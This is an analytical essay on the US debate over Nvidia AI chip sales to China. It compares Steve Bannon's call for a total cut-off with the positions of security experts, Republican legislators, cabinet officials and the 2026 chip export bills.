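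The forecasts disagree about what limits Huawei's chip production. SemiAnalysis forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes Huawei's processors, would have enough factory capacity by the end of 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the previous year's output. But an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory that sit beside the processor. The United States has barred its sale to China since December 2024, and Park reports that the shortage is keeping Huawei's production below its plans.

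This weakens Huang's argument in the short run. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, its output will be the same whether or not Nvidia can sell in China. His argument is stronger over several years, because guaranteed customers give Huawei money to invest and thousands of engineers who find the faults in its software.

He also has a point when he says, in the same May interview, that China had more than enough chips for its national security needs. Comparisons with Nvidia's worldwide output don't refute this, since a military could probably get by on a small fraction of Huawei's production. So a ban is unlikely to keep AI from the Chinese armed forces, the danger suggested by Bannon's talk of a "second kind of nuclear weapon". It has more effect on how widely Chinese companies can use AI and how large a model they can train.

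### What American chips would add

Trump called the H20 "obsolete" in August 2025 and said Huawei had a similar chip. Lennart Heim, an AI researcher then at the RAND think tank, said on ChinaTalk that he disagreed, mainly because of the difference in supply. American officials thought Huawei would make about 200,000 AI chips that year, while some forecasters expected Nvidia to sell China a million H20s.

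The effect would have depended on what the chips were used for. Memory bandwidth matters most for running models. Huawei's 910C can move 3.2 terabytes a second from memory and the H20 can move 4, so a million H20s would have had just over six times the total bandwidth of 200,000 910Cs. Rhodium cites other estimates of Huawei's output that reach 700,000 chips, but even then the H20s would have had about 1.8 times as much bandwidth.

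For training, the H20s would have added much less. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* cites a February 2026 study that puts the 910C close to the H100 in computing power. If the 910C has three-quarters of the H100's power, 200,000 of them can do as many calculations per second as a million H20s.

Running models has also become more important since Nvidia designed the H20. Newer models reason at length before they answer, so each answer takes more computing. Heim pointed out that companies also use the text these models produce to train the next ones. And every H20 contains the high-bandwidth memory that China is not allowed to buy separately.

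The H200 would help with both jobs. A Council on Foreign Relations report, summarised by TrendForce, estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power that year than its own factories could supply until at least 2028 or 2029. Washington approved fewer than 900,000 chips, and very few arrived, so the boost has been far smaller. Still, the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong match the number of 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026, and each H200 is more powerful.

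Chinese laboratories have wanted Nvidia's chips for good reason. Rhodium notes that DeepSeek trained its model on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy. Bannon exaggerates when he says Americans provided China's "entire ecosystem", but he is closer to the truth about chips than Huang was in May.

### Beijing's plans for self-reliance

Bannon said in 2020 that China had decoupled first, by deciding in the spring of 2019 to build technology on its own standards. If he is right, export controls can't be the main reason for China's chip industry, and selling chips won't stop it. But the United States acted against ZTE a year before the date he gives. Rhodium thinks China was already pushing for self-reliance and that the American controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" the effort.

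Chinese policy is now a big problem for Lutnick's plan. Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025) reports that Huawei announced its plans for future AI chips in September 2025, one day after Chinese officials banned certain Nvidia products. Rhodium found that if Washington permits sales of better chips whenever Huawei improves, Chinese officials can get both better domestic chips and better American ones by supporting Huawei. Huawei has also been working on software that would let programs written for CUDA run on its own chips, which would make it easier to leave Nvidia.

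Chinese officials can let in American chips where Chinese chips are weakest, then shut them out once Huawei catches up. That supports Bannon's view that sales would help China through a difficult period without making it dependent for long. But his ban would have changed less than he implies, because Chinese officials were already refusing most of Nvidia's H200s.

### All the chips, or only the best ones?

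The shortage in China is a good reason to restrict powerful data-centre chips, including those like the H20 that are slow at training but good at running models. It is also a reason to limit how many China can buy. Heim wanted the H20 banned, but he said selling a few thousand, or even 200,000, would be very different from selling a million. "If I could ask for one thing, please reduce the quantity," he said.

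None of this shows that every sale does harm. Miller noted that most of the advanced chips China gets from Taiwan go into phones and personal computers. Bannon was talking about Nvidia when he demanded an end to "all the chips", so he probably meant AI chips. But his argument for denying China all Western technology would apply to other chips too.

One practical advantage of a complete ban on AI chips is that it leaves Nvidia no technical limit to design around. Whenever officials set such a limit, Nvidia can design a product that falls just below it, as it did with the H20. Heim had heard credible rumours of an H20 with even faster memory. Officials could get some of the same benefit by capping memory bandwidth and the number of chips, though they would have to keep updating the rules.

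Bannon's programme also assumes that the United States would win the fight that followed. He said in 2020 that "we could break them", and the ZTE case made that sound plausible. But after China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, the Trump administration relaxed several of its own controls. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued on ChinaTalk that the United States still has the upper hand if a trade war escalates. McGuire may be right, but a sudden, total cut-off would invite much harsher retaliation than limits on a few chips. In the remarks quoted here, Bannon doesn't say how American manufacturers would get by without Chinese materials.

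## Where does Bannon stand among Republicans who oppose the sales?

Many Republicans want to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, but Bannon goes further than most of them. He wants to end the trade altogether, while they would ban certain chips, put American buyers first or track chips after they leave the country. Several of the other critics, including senators, House committee chairs and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, have far more power over the policy than he does.

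### Security specialists

On 28 July 2025, two weeks after the H20 reversal, twenty national security experts wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to object. They included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Diana Banks Thompson, a Pentagon official under Barack Obama. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China*, the experts called the decision "a strategic misstep" and warned that the chips would help China modernise its military. Nvidia replied that the H20 would not enhance anyone's military capabilities and would win developers over to American technology.

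In August, Pottinger and Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, made the case at greater length in The Free Press' *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (2025). They asked Trump to halt all H20 sales, block any Blackwell chip designed for China, and close the loopholes that let Chinese companies make, buy or access advanced chips.

Their best evidence came from Chinese buyers. DeepSeek's chief executive had said chip bans were his company's biggest challenge, and a Tencent executive had said he expected the H20 ban to widen the American lead. These statements fit the shortage of chips in China, though the executives might have exaggerated to get a ban lifted.

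Pottinger and Tobin also argued against trying to keep China "addicted" to American technology, citing Nortel and Lucent, two North American telecoms giants that had bet heavily on the Chinese market. Huawei absorbed their expertise, displaced them in China and then beat them abroad. Huang draws the opposite lesson from Huawei's rise. Nortel's collapse also owed a lot to the dot-com crash and an accounting scandal, so it doesn't prove that selling to China ruins a company. But Huawei grew alongside Western competitors, which makes it doubtful that Nvidia's presence would hold back Chinese chipmakers.

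Some of Pottinger and Tobin's arguments resemble Bannon's. They wrote that decades of trade with China had "hollowed out American manufacturing", and they accused Nvidia of choosing Chinese customers over American ones. But they were happy for Nvidia to sell its chips to allies, and they wanted American companies to win the AI race. They treated Huang as a businessman who had talked the president into a bad decision.

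### Legislators

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in July 2025 that officials should set chip limits by comparing a chip with what Chinese firms can make, rather than with other American chips. By that standard, it would not matter that the H20 was only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, as Lutnick had put it.

Lutnick also used Chinese chips as his benchmark, but he wanted to stay "one step ahead" of them so that China kept buying. Moolenaar's benchmark presumably means selling Chinese firms nothing better than what they can already get at home. Its weaknesses are that the limit rises as Huawei improves and that it doesn't cap the number of chips.

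When Trump announced the 15% revenue share in August, Moolenaar objected to that too. He said it would encourage the government to license technology that improves China's AI, and he questioned whether it was legal, according to Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025). The White House answered that it could both raise revenue and protect national security.

Senator Jim Banks of Indiana started with a milder proposal, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority but let Nvidia sell China whatever they didn't want. In a speech on 24 March 2026, excerpted in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Speaks at Hill and Valley Forum on AI Race* (2026), he described the AI race as a "second cold war" and a "moral fight". He also said the Commerce Department had put much of his bill into its H200 rules, and he credited the White House with understanding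 the threat "more than ever before". Bannon seems unlikely to join a panel like the one where Banks spoke, which a venture capitalist moderated and which included an executive from Palantir, a defence software company.

Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip exports to countries such as China and Russia. Huang and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill, and right-wing influencers attacked it in a burst of social media posts. One of Transformer's sources called the posts a "paid influencer campaign", though there is no evidence that Nvidia was involved. Mast wrote that every "so-called MAGA influencer" taking money to post against the bill should be embarrassed.

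### Oren Cass and Laura Loomer

Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, is probably closest to Bannon on economics. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 for a "hard break" with China. In November 2026 he told Curi that Trump's view of China had "always been entirely commercial and transactional", and that the espionage allegations around Huang were the strongest evidence yet that China was an adversary rather than a commercial partner. By then Cass had been warning about Nvidia for more than a year. He makes policy arguments, though, and his quoted remarks don't accuse Huang of serving Beijing.

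Laura Loomer, a pro-Trump activist with a large online following, uses methods closer to Bannon's. Around June 2026 she sent the White House and the Pentagon a report on Huang's links to Tsinghua University in Beijing. He had reportedly agreed to join its business school's advisory board while sitting on a White House science council. Loomer called this a "massive scandal" and said a senior Pentagon official had agreed with her and promised to look into it.

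NDTV's *Laura Loomer vs Jensen Huang Controversy* reports that the same university board includes Tim Cook, Elon Musk, Satya Nadella and Mark Zuckerberg, and that many of its executives also sit on the White House council. Loomer's complaint has the same flaw as Bannon's "agent of influence" label, since it would also apply to much of American big business. The complaint was about Huang's access to the White House, and it came with no reported proposal on chips.

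### What sets Bannon apart

Bannon agrees with all these critics that China is an adversary, and with most of them that advanced chips would strengthen it. Their biggest policy difference is his support for a total cut-off, because the specialists and legislators are trying to keep America's lead in AI rather than bring down the Chinese government.

Bannon accused Huang personally long before it was common. By November 2026 other Republicans were using strong language too. Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska made the unproven claim that a Chinese spy had "compromised and exploited" Huang. Bannon goes further by describing Huang as a participant rather than a target.

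Bannon also distrusts the AI industry as a whole, and this shaped his reaction when Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. On War Room he asked his guest, the broadcaster Eric Bolling, "Have we essentially seen a nationalization of this company?" He added that he had never seen the government take over a board of directors, even in the crash of 2008. In fact, the government did so in September 2008, when a federal regulator took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. *MAGA Insider Rips Trump’s ‘Bailout’ for Sex-Scandal CEO* (Rosciglione, 2026) reports that Bolling preferred the word "bailout".

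Bannon objected here to the government rescuing a powerful company's boss, a complaint more populist than hawkish. Republican senators instead attacked Huang's reinstatement on security grounds. Senator John Cornyn of Texas responded to the board's assurance by asking, "No national security risk? Based on what?" Wilkens (2026), in *GOP Senators Line up To Bash Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement*, noted that the senators conspicuously avoided criticising Trump, who had pushed for the reinstatement. Bannon's question about nationalisation came closer to blaming the administration.

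### Bessent against Lutnick

Trump's officials were divided as well. Sacks and Huang argued that the United States could win the AI race only if American companies dominated the world market, and that Nvidia's success would help the others succeed. Lutnick hoped to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which leads to much the same policy. Bessent and his allies would rather preserve the American lead by denying China the technology. Raw Story's *Cracks emerge in Trump's Cabinet as Nvidia CEO's return blindsides China hawks* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post analysis, puts Secretary of State Marco Rubio on Bessent's side and Trump on Lutnick's.

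The dispute became public on 13 November, the day after Huang resigned, when Bessent accused Lutnick of failing to stop China from getting Nvidia's most advanced chips (Schifrin, 2026, *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*). The argument was largely about Megaspeed, the Singapore customer suspected of diverting chips. Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US trade representative's office had wanted Megaspeed on an export blacklist for months, but "Commerce has the pen." According to Croucher, Bessent had reportedly confronted Lutnick about it in the White House Situation Room, though the Commerce Department denies this. Commerce blacklisted the company on 23 November, the day Huang got his job back.

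Lutnick's position is a little puzzling. He argued for selling to China in July 2025, but in March 2026 an anonymous Republican operative told Transformer that Huang and Sacks were clashing with Bessent "and, to some degree," Lutnick. None of the main accounts of the November dispute explains a change of sides, and there may not have been one. The March claim came from one person, who hedged it, and the same article mentions that Lutnick had reportedly just spent time with Huang at a private reception.

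The March article was also largely about officials who resented Huang for going over their heads to Trump. Lutnick could have resented that while agreeing with Huang about the sales. By November the main question was whether the Commerce Department had enforced its own rules, and Lutnick had to defend his department.

Bessent hasn't consistently opposed the sales either. In August 2025 he called the 15% revenue share a "beta test" for other industries, which seems inconsistent with wanting the sales to stop.

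### The chip bills

In 2025 the Senate put Banks's GAIN AI Act into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members like to attach measures that might fail alone. Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act with White House backing, and negotiators dropped it from the final bill.

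Banks tried again in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act. He got it into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026), four months before the scandal over Huang. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

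House and Senate leaders then agreed to include three chip measures in the final package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out their terms:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also targets Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad, where they can use advanced chips without importing them.
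- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips that companies ship abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. He approved them on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying this was the first time he had signalled support.

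Curi wrote in November that Congress was warming to legislation aimed at Bannon's goal of cutting off all the chips. These bills would do much less. Trump hasn't approved Blackwell sales to China, so the ban wouldn't stop any current licensed sales, but it would prevent him from approving them, which he suggested in August 2025 he might do.

The H200 would remain legal to sell with a licence. Congress could object during the 30 days, but its objection would probably take effect only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overturn executive decisions without passing a law. It is unclear whether the bill would cover the RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered by the million.

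The measures had a good chance of becoming law, though Congress had not passed them as of 7 December. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that some Republicans had also signalled that tighter controls might win a veto-proof majority.

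Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, disagreed. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, he urged Congress to leave the chip measures out of the bill to avoid harming the American chip industry (Tiahrt, 2026).

Banks was still pressing the Senate to act after the hearing with Huang. Citing the Reagan National Defense Survey, he said that over 60% of Americans opposed sending China the highest-end chips, which slightly overstates the result. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) puts support for strict limits on such sales at 57%, with 36% against. The survey's 64% figure came from a broader question about whether chip trade policy should put preventing a Chinese military advantage ahead of letting American firms sell abroad.

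### The Senate questions Huang

Scott approved the measures shortly before he opened the Banking Committee's hearing with Huang on 3 December. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," he said. He was talking about smuggling, middlemen and remote access, though the line sounds like Bannon. The bill he had just approved would leave room for licensed sales. He also told Nvidia to preserve all its records on the matter, according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

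Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were how Huang had spent years raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and why the government had let him, not questions about his affairs. She accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify the sales.

Republicans were about as harsh. Mollman and Feldman report that Katie Britt of Alabama suggested Huang's mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety, and that Pete Ricketts of Nebraska questioned his credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang blamed bad actors in a complex supply chain for the chips that had reached China, but senators of both parties rejected that explanation, according to *Huang faces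 bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports* (Touchberry, 2026).

The senators also targeted the officials who oversee Nvidia. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Has Bannon changed anything?

There is no public evidence that Bannon has changed a vote or a decision on chips. None of the main accounts of the licences or the bills credits him with doing so.

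Trump's decisions have mostly gone against Bannon. Less than three months after Bannon called for Huang's arrest, Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. In 2026 he took Huang to Beijing, seated him at the head table of a state dinner and helped him get his job back.

Huang could phone Trump directly, and Nvidia's share price matters to a president who watches the stock market closely. A broadcaster would struggle to overcome those advantages. An AI industry source, speaking to Transformer, described Huang's leverage as "If my thing goes down, the whole market goes down." Nvidia's shares rose more than 32% on the news of his return.

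The administration tightened some policies. For example, it blacklisted Megaspeed and promised tougher action against middlemen. But Bessent and several departments had been asking for the blacklisting from inside the government, so they are much more likely than War Room to have caused it. News that Nvidia had halted its licensed shipments came out a day after Axios published Bannon's demand to cut off all the chips, but the company faced much more serious problems that week than Bannon's demand.

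In Congress, Banks and Mast had been working on their bills well before November 2026, and the scandal seems to have brought them much of the remaining support. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that "the political reality has changed" on export controls regardless of Huang's return. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, another longtime hawk, said he had warned the administration "from the start" about smuggling and remote access.

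Bannon could still have helped indirectly. Republicans who cross Trump on chips risk angering his voters, and a popular pro-Trump host who attacks Nvidia every few weeks may reduce that risk. If somebody did pay influencers to attack the AI OVERWATCH Act, they must have thought opinion in Trump's base could affect its chances. But the influencers' posts didn't keep the bill out of the Senate's defence package in July, so pressure from right-wing media may not have much effect on this issue, whichever side it comes from.
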